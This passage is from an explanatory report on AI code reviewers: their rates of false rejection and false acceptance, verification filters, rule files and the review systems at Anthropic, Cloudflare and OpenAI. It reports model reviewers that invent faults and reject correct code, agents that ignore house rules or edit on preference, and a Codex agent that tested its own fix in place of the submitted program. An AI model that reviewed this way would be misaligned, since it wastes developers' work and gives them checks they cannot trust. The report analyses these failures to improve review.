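The adjudicated rates may be slightly too low. The search concentrated on rejected programs, so a defective program that every model accepted probably still counts as correct. The rates also depend on how strictly "correct" is defined. If programs that fail only at a numeric limit stay in the correct group, false rejection is 5.0% for the verdict-only prompt and 8.7% for explain-and-fix.

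### What the explanations and fixes added

The longer prompt produces explanations that a developer can check. Language models judged that the explanation identified the planted fault in 99.5% of the prompt's 3,643 correct rejections of audited faulty programs. Jin and Chen reported much lower figures, 38% to 75%, but they measured whether the explanation matched the benchmark's category for the bug. An explanation can point to the right line and still call the fault "missing logic" where the benchmark calls it a wrong value.

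The proposed fixes for those faulty programs passed the task's tests in 93.1% of reviews. The figure was 85.1% on the two strongest sets of tests, so some fixes on the other sets probably passed only because the tests were weak.

Fixes to correct programs were riskier. Of 406 fixes to programs labeled "correct", 71 failed the tests or didn't run. Some of the others fixed hidden defects. Among the 121 fixes to programs that still counted as correct after adjudication, 35 (28.9%) failed or didn't run. A pipeline that applied every proposed fix without testing it would break some working code. Using the verdict-only prompt and requesting a diagnosis only after a rejection might avoid some of the extra false alarms, but Farrag didn't test this.

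### Showing the reviewer what the code does

Many requirements include examples, such as "for input 5, return 120". Farrag ran each program on its examples and added the results to the explain-and-fix prompt. This lowered false rejection by 1.5 points and false acceptance by 0.5 points on the audited labels. On the adjudicated labels, false rejection fell by only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. One likely reason is that a model can always object to an input that the examples don't cover.

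Letting the reviewer run code did not stop it from rejecting correct programs either. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, 300 audited HumanEval programs and permission to run Python. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs, but it rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). According to the logs, the agent ran commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of these, it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and then ran only the fix, which could not show whether the original was broken. A reviewer should run the submitted code on the input that it says will fail.

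### The fix-guided filter

Jin and Chen proposed a way to catch false rejections automatically. Their fix-guided verification filter is an ordinary program that treats the model's proposed fix as a claim to test. If the fix behaves exactly like the original, the original probably didn't need fixing. The filter works as follows:

1. The model rejects a program and supplies a fix. The filter ignores acceptances.
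2. Another model generates extra test inputs from the specification.
3. The filter runs the original and the fix on the existing tests and on the new inputs.
4. If both pass and give the same outputs, the filter changes the verdict to "accept".
5. If the original passes and the fix fails, it also changes the verdict to "accept", on the theory that the model damaged working code.
6. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
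7. If both fail, the filter goes back to the existing tests alone and lets the model judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

Suppose a reviewer rejects `apply_discount` and proposes a fix that only stops the total from going below zero. Both versions pass the shop's three tests, which check almost nothing. If the generated inputs include a cart worth 4 and a discount code worth 10, the original returns −6 and the fix returns 0, so the rejection stands. If every generated cart is worth more than its discount, the two versions agree and the filter overturns a correct rejection. Step 5 has a similar weakness, because a reviewer can find a real fault and still write a bad fix.

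In the original experiment, the filter cut the average false rejection rate under the explain-and-fix prompt from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The false acceptance rate rose slightly in most cases. Farrag ran the same filter on the newer models' verdicts on the audited Python programs, using different sets of tests.

| Tests available to the filter | False rejection | False acceptance |
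|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Released tests, MBPP assertions never called | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| Full benchmark tests | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Only the examples in the requirement | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The examples in the requirement worked as well as the full tests, which is encouraging because a real reviewer would have only the examples. Most of the reversals came from comparing the two programs on generated inputs. The uncalled MBPP assertions led the filter to accept more faulty programs that the models had correctly rejected: 19, compared with 11 with the full tests.

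With the full tests, the filter overturned only 62 of 195 supposedly false rejections, partly because many of the remaining rejections were correct. In 82 cases, the fix and the original code gave different outputs on a generated input. The fix's output matched the requirement in 57 of these cases, and the original's did in 2. On programs with no confirmed defect, the filter overturned 30 of 58 rejections. The filter could do worse on new code, since a project's existing tests may not cover the behaviour that the change adds.

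### How many rejections are right

A false-rejection rate of 5.9% sounds low, but correct programs usually outnumber faulty ones. Precision, here the share of rejections that are right, follows from the share of submissions that are faulty (*d*), the false-acceptance rate (*a*) and the false-rejection rate (*r*):

precision = *d*(1 − *a*) / [*d*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *d*)*r*]

With the explain-and-fix prompt and adjudicated labels, the reviewer accepts 0.8% of faulty submissions (*a*) and rejects 5.9% of correct ones (*r*). If 10 of 100 submissions are faulty, it rejects on average 9.9 of the faulty ones and 5.3 of the 90 correct ones, so about 65% of its rejections are right. If only 1 of 100 is faulty, it almost always rejects that one but also rejects an average of 5.8 of the 99 correct ones, so only about 15% of its rejections are right.

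| Prompt and labels | Rejections that are right, 10 of 100 faulty | Rejections that are right, 1 of 100 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, adjudicated | 75% | 21% |
| Explain and fix, adjudicated | 65% | 15% |
| Explain and fix, audited | 41% | 6% |

If 1 submission in 100 is faulty, the false-rejection rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the rejections to be right. A team with a very good author agent should therefore not let such a reviewer block changes on its own. Acceptances are far more reliable. If 10 submissions in 100 are faulty, fewer than 1 in 1,000 accepted programs would be faulty, provided that real faults are as easy to catch as the ones in these benchmarks.

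*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared faults that AI code generators had made with faults planted by changing one detail, such as an operator, in the same 42 designs. Twelve models missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 planted ones. Planted faults make up much of the Python and Java benchmarks, so the false-acceptance rates there are probably lower than in real work.

### Differences between models

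Mahmud's main experiment used 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Simulation had confirmed that one module in each pair was correct and the other faulty. The twelve models judged each module separately, without running it. The share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 5.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 13.2% and GPT-5.4 at 28.9%. The share of faulty modules they missed varied much less. Eleven models missed at most 3.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B missed 26.3%.

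GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of faults and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%, so a team that measured only missed faults would rate GPT-4.1 slightly better. But GPT-4.1 would also reject more than half of the correct modules. Even with Haiku's lower false-rejection rate, only about 35% of rejections would be correct if 1 module in 100 were faulty.

The rate at which a model rejects correct code doesn't carry over from one kind of code to another. In Farrag's test, Haiku rejected 10.8% of the audited correct programs under the verdict-only prompt, though some of those programs had hidden defects. A team should test its reviewer on both correct and faulty examples of the team's own code.

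The causes of false rejection in Verilog resemble those in Python. Models misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements about timing or coding conventions, and rejected legal constructs.

### Asking for the reasons first

A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so reasoning that comes after the verdict can't change it. All three of Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict first. Mahmud instead asked for the reason before the verdict and told models to trace the logic step by step. This raised the accuracy of three models that normally give short answers by 11 to 16 points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules. Changing only the order raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Asking for the same tracing after the verdict tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by about a point. Models that already reason at length before answering changed little.

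Giving the verdict before the explanation also accounts for some of the contradictions between the two. In one case, a model called a module correct, then worked through the logic and concluded that it was faulty. Fifteen answers in Mahmud's main test had this problem, and putting the explanation first corrected all of them.

The false rejection rate also depends on what the model is asked to reason about. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) had models list a requirement's obligations and check the code against each one, much as a specification reviewer does. On HumanEval, this lowered GPT-4o's false rejection rate from 47.6% to 28.0%. The rate fell to 14.6% when the model instead described what the code should do and what it does, and compared the two. But on MBPP, listing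 the obligations raised the rate from 36.3% to 51.7%. The experiment used only correct programs, so it can't show whether either method also made the model miss more faults.

### From short functions to whole repositories

Short functions are a good test of whether a model can read a requirement and some code without inventing a fault, and they allow fair comparisons between prompts and models. However, the exercises are public, so models may have seen the reference programs in training. Everything the reviewer needs also fits on one page, whereas a change to a real codebase can depend on files the reviewer hasn't opened and usually has to meet many requirements at once. If a reviewer had a 5.9% chance of wrongly judging each of 20 requirements unmet, and the errors were independent, it would find fault with 70% of correct changes.

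In real codebases, specification checks can also accept incorrect code more often than they reject correct code. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues in ten open-source Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the projects' own tests, most often because the change left out something the issue required. In one case, the program had to refuse any value other than true or false. The agent's check looked right, but the program still accepted the number 1 because Python treats it as equal to true.

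Reviewers that saw only the diff rarely noticed omissions. In a first set of 32 attempts, Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine changes with an omission, and GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects. Guo and colleagues deliberately chose reviewers weaker than the author agent, so current models may do better.

More information made the reviewers stricter but not more accurate. On the other 122 attempts, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an organised list of requirements, code changes and possible gaps that no one had checked. It caught 69% of the faulty changes but rejected 62% of the acceptable ones. When it saw the results of the projects' official tests instead, it judged all 122 correctly. However, the same tests defined which changes were faulty, so the results nearly gave it the answer, and a team reviewing new work wouldn't have those results.

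Guo and colleagues therefore tried a substitute that a team could use. A model wrote a new test for each issue, and the pipeline kept the test only if the unchanged code failed it. The pipeline also checked for errors that the change had introduced, and sent unresolved cases to Llama 3.1 8B. The pipeline caught 76% of the faulty changes but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. Of the changes that failed their generated test, 82% were faulty, but only 30% of those that passed were acceptable, because a single test can easily miss the behaviour that the author agent left out.

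## Reviewing code for defects and house standards

A specification reviewer works through a list of requirements, but a code reviewer has no such list for defects, because nobody can write down every way a program might fail. It may have a long list of house rules, but only a few will apply to any one change. It can also object to anything it would have written differently, so its findings need sorting before anyone acts on them.

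### Defects, rule breaches and preferences

A defect makes the program do something wrong. To report one, the reviewer should be able to name an input or a chain of events and the bad result that follows. A rule breach is code that violates a written team standard, and the reviewer should be able to quote the rule and point to the line. If the reviewer can show neither a bad result nor a breach of a written rule, the objection is a preference.

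The discarded exception in `apply_discount` breaks a house rule, because the shop's programmers have banned discarding exceptions. It is also a defect, because a customer can use a code while the log is down and leave no record. Breaches and defects don't always coincide. A function that tried to delete a temporary file and ignored the error when the file was already gone would break the same rule, but no customer would notice. The total of −6 is a defect that no house rule covers.

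Line 7 of `apply_discount` picks the starting price with a one-line conditional expression. A reviewer might find a four-line `if` easier to read, but the program would behave identically and the team has no rule against conditional expressions, so the objection is a preference. If the team adopted such a rule, line 7 would breach it.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 faults in 25 pull requests to open-source projects and had three Claude models review the changes and repair what they found, five times each. When the fault was visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name, each model repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. When the change broke a rule about the project's structure or process, such as a ban on the data layer importing web pages' code, each model repaired it in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs. Some projects had instruction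 files covering part of the rules, but in most cases the agents had to guess them. The agents also acted on preferences, usually editing the code even when Wynter gave them correct changes to review.

### Which rules a program can enforce

An ordinary program can enforce a rule if facts it can extract from the code show whether the rule was followed. For example, a linter can check whether a function's name starts with a lowercase letter, but not whether the name describes what the function does. *Checkstyle+* (2025) divides the rules in Google's Java style guide on this basis. The existing linter checks line length, spacing and imports, and a language model checks nine rules on naming and documentation.

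Many rules fall between these cases, because a program can check something close to the rule but not the rule itself. A linter can block every `except` followed by `pass`, which would catch the discarded exception. But if the author agent replaced `pass` with `return cart.total`, the code would still discard the exception and the linter would miss it. A reviewer that checks code against the purpose of the ban should object to both versions.

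Suppose the shop had a rule that errors must help the user. `apply_discount` refuses codes with the messages "expired" and "already used". A program can check that each refusal contains some text, but two careful reviewers could disagree about whether "expired" helps a customer. The shop could narrow the disagreement by rewriting the rule as "Every refusal gives the reason and a next step." Both messages would then clearly fail, because neither gives a next step. A model would still have to read the messages, but applying the rule would take much less judgement.

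Two attempts to turn projects' rules into programs suggest how many rules can be checked mechanically. In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) generated 788 checks from instruction files for 12 Python projects. Of these, 296 inspect the commands an agent runs, 241 look for patterns in the code, 158 test the program's structure, and 93 (12%) need a model's judgement. The share needing judgement is probably higher elsewhere, because Sharma had a model write the instruction files partly from the projects' linter settings. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,759 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects. They wrote a checker for each of the 823 rules that were mandatory and left evidence a program could inspect. By their count, 64% of the checkers only approximate the rule.

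General-purpose linters don't come with a project's own rules. Wynter ran nine free analysis tools with their standard settings on the 31 planted faults, and together they found 8. The commercial checker made by Wynter's own company found all 31, but it had the projects' rules. The free tools' low score is a reason to write custom linter rules, and it doesn't show that linters can't enforce such rules.

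Sharma's system blocks an action that fails a mechanical check, but only warns when a model judges that the code has broken a rule. This division makes sense for house standards generally, because a linter can safely stop a change, while a model's opinion on whether a message is helpful should go to someone who can overrule it.

### How house rules reach the reviewer

Most teams give agents their rules in plain-text files stored with the code. Many coding agents read a file called `AGENTS.md` at the start of each session. Anthropic's equivalent is `CLAUDE.md`, although Claude Code has also supported `AGENTS.md` since September 18, 2026, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026). In that paper's census of 22,854 open-source repositories, 98.2% of those with such files had at least one rule in them, and 88.7% had rules about the code itself. The rest of the files'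 content is mostly description and pointers to commands, which an author agent needs more than a reviewer does.

A third file, `REVIEW.md`, holds instructions only for reviewing. Anthropic's review service inserts the file's text into the instructions of every agent in a review, where it takes priority over the service's defaults. The shop's file might look like this.

```markdown
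## Always check
- No code catches an error and discards it, even in ways
  the linter misses. If discarding the error loses the record
  of a sale or a discount, report it as Important.
- Every refusal gives the reason and a next step.
```

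## Do not report
- Anything the linter already enforces
- Other ways to write code that works
```

Giving every agent every rule ensures that none goes unread, but this becomes unwieldy as the list grows. In Kleene, a review system at the Japanese property company GA technologies, the reviewer first sees every rule's triggers, which describe when the rule applies, and then opens only the rules that seem relevant. This works with hundreds of rules, but the review misses any relevant rule that the reviewer doesn't open.

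Teams also need a way to decide which review rules to write down. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 55% said they put their repository's or team's review expectations into reusable AI instructions. Anthropic recommends adding a correction to `CLAUDE.md` the second time a review flags the same mistake. Kleene's builders look for rules in old review comments. They show a model the change a colleague commented on, without the comment, and let the model review it up to three times. If the model makes the same point unprompted, the team doesn't need a rule for it. The model failed to reproduce 627 of the 974 comments tested.

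Rule files go out of date, and an agent will follow an outdated rule as readily as a current one. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a reviewer dedicated to this problem. If a change replaces the project's testing tool without updating `AGENTS.md`, for example, the reviewer asks for an update. It also objects to filler such as "write clean code", which gives an agent nothing to check.

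### How faithfully models apply written rules

Most of the evidence comes from agents that write code under house standards rather than review it. It still shows how many breaches a reviewer has to find, and how well the same kind of model follows the same kind of rules file.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected instruction files from 268 repositories, along with the changes agents made while those files were in force. They had a model write a small program to test each instruction, and could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant change. Agents always followed 54.4% of these instructions and never followed 37.3%, with an average compliance rate of 59.8%. These figures are rough, because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes, and only 67 of the 94 test programs the researchers inspected tested the instruction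 correctly. But most instructions were still either always or never followed when the researchers looked only at those with at least five relevant changes. A development team may therefore benefit more from finding out which rules agents ignore than from restating every rule more forcefully.

Dang and colleagues tested four models on 500 programming tasks and found that agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. The agents had the address of the project's documentation and an instruction to read it, but tried to open it in only 28.9% of runs. When the team put all the rules in one local file, nearly all the agents read it, but they still broke about a third of the applicable rules.

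Giving agents the rules file helped most with arbitrary conventions. Compliance with rules on commits (saved sets of changes) and their messages rose from around 60% to nearly 90%. Agents already followed about 84% of the rules on language style without the file, and it barely improved on that. They did worst on rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI, and followed less than a third of these even with the file. In runs that solved the programming task, half of the breaches were in how the agent worked, such as skipping a required test run, and a reviewer that sees only the finished diff can't detect these.

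The best controlled test doesn't support a strict limit on the length of rule files, although common advice is to keep them short. Anthropic warns that a long `REVIEW.md` dilutes the rules that matter, and Cloudflare's reviewer flags files of more than 200 lines. For the test, reported in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function with a particular comment and ran 1,650 sessions with different versions of the file. The file's length (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position and a contradictory rule in another file had no detectable effect on compliance. The odds of compliance did fall by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote in a session. However, McMillan tested only one very simple rule, surrounded by padding. A reviewer applying 50 real rules has to weigh each of them against the code, which the test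 didn't cover.

In Sharma's experiment, GPT-5.2 attempted 300 tasks with the rules in its instructions, and 67.0% of its final changes broke none of them. This share rose to 88.3% when executable checks reported each breach as the model worked, but fell to 50.3% when Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed each change against the rules and sent back comments. The drop is hard to trust because Sharma reports the same count of clean changes, 151 out of 300, from the executable checks and from the reviewer's own verdicts, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. The comparison also favoured the executable checks, because they were used to measure success.

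The most detailed study of reviewers comes from Kleene. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) tracked 464 rules over 65 days of use. The reviewer cited 259 of them at least once, 195 led to at least one comment that it didn't withhold, and 94 led to a recorded code change. The records can't show whether the 205 uncited rules never applied or the reviewer overlooked them. The reviewer also didn't always enforce the rules it cited. Of 79 further comments that the team read closely, 45 asked for no change, often because the reviewer judged that the rule applied but that the code already met the rule's purpose or a fix could wait.

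Asada and colleagues also built 20 small changes around five rules. Ten needed a comment, and the other ten looked similar but didn't need one, because either the rule didn't apply or one of its stated exceptions did. Claude Opus 5 reviewed each change under three conditions: with no rule, with the old review comment that the rule came from, and with the rule itself.

| What the reviewer had | Reported the problem (of 10) | Demanded a change it shouldn't have (of 10) |
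|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 4 |
| The original review comment | 8 | 6 |
| The written rule | 10 | 4 |

With the written rule, the reviewer found every problem, but it was no better at leaving acceptable code alone than a reviewer with no rule. In two of its four unwarranted demands, it recognised that the rule didn't apply but recommended a similar change on other grounds, so it was still expressing a preference. With the original comments instead of the rule, the reviewer found nearly as many problems. One comment, a single sentence asking a colleague to write a word out in full, was enough for the model to object to different abbreviations in new code. With only five rules and one person scoring the results, the differences between the comments and the rules could be due to chance.

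### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic launched a review service for pull requests in March 2026, after using it internally for months. A review has five steps, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Code Review*.

1. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code at the same time. Each looks for a different class of fault, such as logic errors or security holes.
2. A verification step checks each candidate finding against what the code actually does and drops those that don't hold up.
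3. The service merges findings that describe the same fault.
4. It ranks the rest by severity. "Important" means a bug to fix before merging, and "nit" means a minor issue. A third label marks bugs that were in the code before the change.
5. It posts each finding as a comment on the relevant line, with its reasoning in a section that the reader can expand. It neither approves nor blocks the change.

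Suppose the service reviewed `apply_discount`. The agent looking for logic errors might report the total of −6, and that an unknown code would crash the function because `discount` would be empty. The verification step would open `find_discount`. If that function already rejects unknown codes with a clear error, the crash can't happen and the step would drop the finding. Two other agents might both flag lines 9 to 12, one for breaking the house rule and the other for losing records, and the service would merge their reports. Anthropic doesn't specify whether verification runs the code or only traces it. Tracing would be enough here, but a fault that depends on timing or on another service is much harder to confirm by reading.

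The severity of the discarded exception would depend on how the reviewer justified reporting it. By default, the service treats a breach of `CLAUDE.md` as a nit, so a report that only quoted the rule would rank low. A report that traced the lost records to the exception would describe a bug and could rank as Important. Teams can use `REVIEW.md` to change these defaults, cap the number of nits, or require a file and line as evidence for any claim about behaviour. Without changes, the service concentrates on bugs that would break a live product and ignores formatting and missing tests, so a team can't rely on it to audit the test suite.

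*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, includes results from the company's own pull requests. The share that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before Code Review to 54% with it. Code Review reported findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 findings per pull request, and on 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, with an average of 0.5. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a live service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

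A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. At that price, a team that opens 100 pull requests a week would pay roughly $1,500 to $2,500 a week to have each one reviewed once. Reviewing again after every update multiplies the cost.

After the rise from 16% to 54%, far more changes get a substantive response. The figure doesn't measure how many of the comments were right, since a reviewer that invented faults would also raise it. On accuracy, the announcement reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect.

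The published figure is the share of findings that engineers marked incorrect. Measuring precision would require someone to judge every finding, or a random sample. Anthropic's documentation describes a voluntary rating, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each comment that the developer can ignore. The announcement doesn't explain how engineers marked findings in the internal trial, or how many they rated. If an unrated finding counts as not incorrect, the figure could be low mainly because few people click. Suppose 200 of 1,000 findings were wrong and engineers marked 8 of those. Only 0.8% of findings would be marked incorrect, but precision would be 80%. The true precision may be much higher than that, but it can't be determined from the published figure. The figure also doesn't measure recall, because nobody can mark a fault that the service never reported.

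### Cloudflare's reviewers

Cloudflare first tried several existing AI review tools, but found them too inflexible for a company of its size. It then gave a model the diff and one general prompt asking for bugs. The model reported syntax errors that didn't exist and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. After that, the company built a system of up to seven specialised reviewers under a coordinator, with fewer reviewers for small changes. The reviewers cover code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, the company's written engineering standards, and the upkeep of `AGENTS.md`.

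Each reviewer has a list of what to report and a list of what not to report, and Cloudflare considers the second list more valuable. The security reviewer must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, problems in code the change doesn't affect, and suggestions to use a different library. For `apply_discount`, these rules should exclude a warning that someone who had already broken into the shop's database could create fake discount codes.

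Cloudflare's coordinator runs on a stronger model than the reviewers. It merges duplicate findings and drops those that are speculative, trivial or contrary to the project's conventions. It can also approve or block a change, and is set to favour approval. If it is unsure about a finding, it reads the source code. Anthropic's service instead puts candidate findings in general through a separate verification step.

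Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (another name for pull requests) in 5,169 repositories. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds. The average cost was $1.19 per review, or about $3.25 per merge request, since the system reviewed each one 2.7 times on average. A review with the full set of agents averaged $1.68, less than an eighth of the low end of Anthropic's range. But Anthropic's figure is the price customers pay for a deliberately slow and thorough review, while Cloudflare's is an internal cost that counts one of its models as free because it runs on the company's own platform.

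Cloudflare reports 159,103 findings in total, about 1.2 per review. Its breakdown by reviewer adds up to only 145,207, and the company doesn't explain the difference.

| Reviewer | Findings | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 74,898 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 26,432 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 14,615 | 0.4% |
| Security | 11,985 | 4.0% |
| Engineering standards | 9,654 | 2.3% |
| `AGENTS.md` upkeep | 6,878 | 0.3% |
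| Releases | 745 | 2.6% |

By Cloudflare's own counts, the code quality reviewer's share of critical findings is twice the security reviewer's, although Cloudflare states that the security reviewer's is the highest. The reviewer for written standards produced about 7% of the findings. More than half of all findings were suggestions, the lowest of three severity levels, which Cloudflare defines as improvements worth considering. Some of these will be preferences that the lists failed to exclude.

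Cloudflare credits the lists for the low number of findings per review, but it didn't publish a comparison with and without them or say how many findings were correct. A review with few findings could still contain mostly false alarms or miss real faults.

The company describes what its reviewers regularly miss. The reviewers lack information about why a system is designed as it is, so they can't tell whether a change takes it in the right direction. They also struggle with faults that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, and with effects on other systems. For example, if someone changed `apply_discount` to return the size of the discount instead of the new total, a reviewer could point out that the result had a new meaning, but couldn't confirm that the separate programs for receipts and refunds had changed to match.

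## Which findings are worth reporting

Even a correct finding can waste a developer's time. The developer has to read the comment, open the code and decide whether the fault is real, and a wrong comment may also lead to a needless change. After enough false alarms, developers start skipping the reviewer's comments, including the correct ones. A reviewer that reports every possible fault can therefore catch more bugs than one that reports fewer and still be worse overall.

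### The value of a finding

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained for its coding agent, Codex. They want it to report the findings that score highest on this expression:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is one minus that. The cost saved is the harm the fault would have done if it had gone through. The cost of checking applies to every finding, right or wrong. The cost of a false alarm is the further harm that a wrong finding does, such as a needless edit or lost trust.

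Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that `apply_discount` can produce a negative total. In invented figures, the bug would cost the shop 240 minutes of refunds and repairs, checking the finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The value of reporting it is

0.8 × 240 − 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 179 minutes.

The reviewer might also suggest replacing the one-line conditional expression with a four-line `if`. It is 40% sure that the team would find this clearer. The change would save 2 minutes of future reading, considering it takes 3 minutes, and a false alarm costs 5. The value is now

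0.4 × 2 − 3 − 0.6 × 5 = −5.2 minutes.

If the reviewer had reported the bug along with 40 remarks like this one, the total would have been 179 − 208 = −29 minutes. The team would have been better off without the review, even though it caught a serious bug.

Setting the expression to zero gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth reporting:

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

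For the negative total this is 25/255, or about 10%, so the reviewer should report even a weak suspicion. For the style remark it is 8/7, which is more than 1, so the remark isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the similar example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. A reviewer that applied one confidence threshold to every finding would get many of these decisions wrong.

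The expression is only as accurate as the estimates that go into it, and models are poor at judging whether a finding is right. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) reports a test on 359 review comments, 130 of which were untrustworthy. Models were strongly biased towards trusting the comments, and even Sentinel, the paper's proposed system, identified only 38% of the untrustworthy ones.

The harm that reporting a finding prevents is also hard to estimate. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, the software engineer Cate (2026) had AI agents turn 4,176 old review comments from one open-source team into 57 checks and apply them to about 500 recently merged pull requests. The agents found around 700 issues, 71% of which neither people nor review bots had raised. They could follow 345 of these missed issues through later changes to the code. A bug fix or reversal later touched the same lines in 20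 cases, compared with about 17 expected from the rate for other new code in the same pull requests. This suggests that many correct findings prevent little harm in the short term, though the follow-up lasted only 2 to 42 days and couldn't detect slower harms, such as code becoming harder to change.

### Choosing between precision and recall

Instructions can shift a reviewer's balance between precision and recall. Trębacz and colleagues tried instructions ranging from "report only the most critical and certain faults" to "share as many findings as possible". With stricter instructions, the reviewer raised fewer false alarms but missed more real bugs. OpenAI accepts somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy. Teams can choose a different balance in their `AGENTS.md` files.

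Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured the benefit of having a reviewer report more findings. They gave agents pull requests that each contained a known bug, and compared a default prompt, which asks only for important findings, with one that asks for a comprehensive list. The table covers bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging.

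| Model | Findings per pull request | Known bugs among the top ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.7 → 4.4 | 71.5% → 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.8 → 9.3 | 86.0% → 87.2% |

Across 100 pull requests, the comprehensive prompt makes Opus 4.8 write about 170 more comments and find about seven more of the known bugs. The same prompt makes Opus 5 write 350 more comments and find about one more known bug. Some of the extra comments may point to other real faults, which Yang and colleagues did not count. Still, a prompt that helps one model find bugs can mostly add comments to read when used with the next model.

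The differences between products are larger. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own review tool with Codex and Claude Code on AACR-Bench, a collection of pull requests with known issues. Codex found only 5% of the issues, but 28% of its comments matched one. With two of the models tested, Claude Code found 23% to 29% of the issues, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched one, so a developer would read about 13 comments for each match. OpenCodeReview's tool found 12% to 20% of the issues, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched one. The tool's developers have an interest in that result, and a comment that matches no known issue may still be right.

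Reporting too little is also harmful. A reviewer that doesn't report the negative total causes no false alarm, but the shop loses the 179 minutes that reporting it would have saved. Developers complain about incomplete comments as well as noise. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, incompleteness was the most common problem with AI review comments, and 54% of developers said it happened at least half the time.

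### Why a training reviewer needs a different setting

Trębacz and colleagues argue that a reviewer used to train a code-writing model should favour recall. Nobody reads its individual verdicts, so the term for checking effort in the expression is almost zero, and false alarms do much less harm. But a missed fault rewards the model for writing bad code. The training reviewer can also have extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the developer wanted.

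A strict verifier does less harm when faults are common, as they may be among a model's training attempts. If 30% of submissions were faulty, only 12.1% of rejections would be of correct code, based on Farrag's adjudicated rates for the explain-and-fix prompt.

A verifier that reviews code for people has to work with incomplete specifications and changing conventions, and it has to keep their trust. According to Trębacz and colleagues, using the same verifier to train models could make it fail at both jobs. A model trained with an oversensitive verifier might learn to write overly cautious code, for example by wrapping every line of `apply_discount` in error handling. OpenAI therefore trains its deployed reviewer as a separate task. The argument is plausible, but OpenAI didn't publish an experiment comparing one shared verifier with two separate ones.

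### OpenAI's results in use

OpenAI's reviewer leaves comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Within OpenAI's own engineering work, 52.7% of comments lead to a change. OpenAI published these percentages in December 2025 but didn't report how many comments they were based on.

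The gap between 46% and 53% has several possible explanations. The reviewer may be wrong more often about Codex's code, or that code may contain fewer real faults, which would lower precision even if the reviewer were equally skilled. People may also follow up less on work they handed to an agent. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both groups of pull requests, but acknowledge that the groups differ.

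A code change after a comment shows that someone thought the comment worth acting on. But developers can act on a wrong comment, especially when an agent makes the edit for them, and OpenAI notes that Codex often helps with these changes. If developers agree with a comment but postpone the work, the measure counts the comment as a failure. It also gives a corrected typo the same weight as a prevented outage and leaves out faults the reviewer missed. Some of those faults may be in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that received no comment. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

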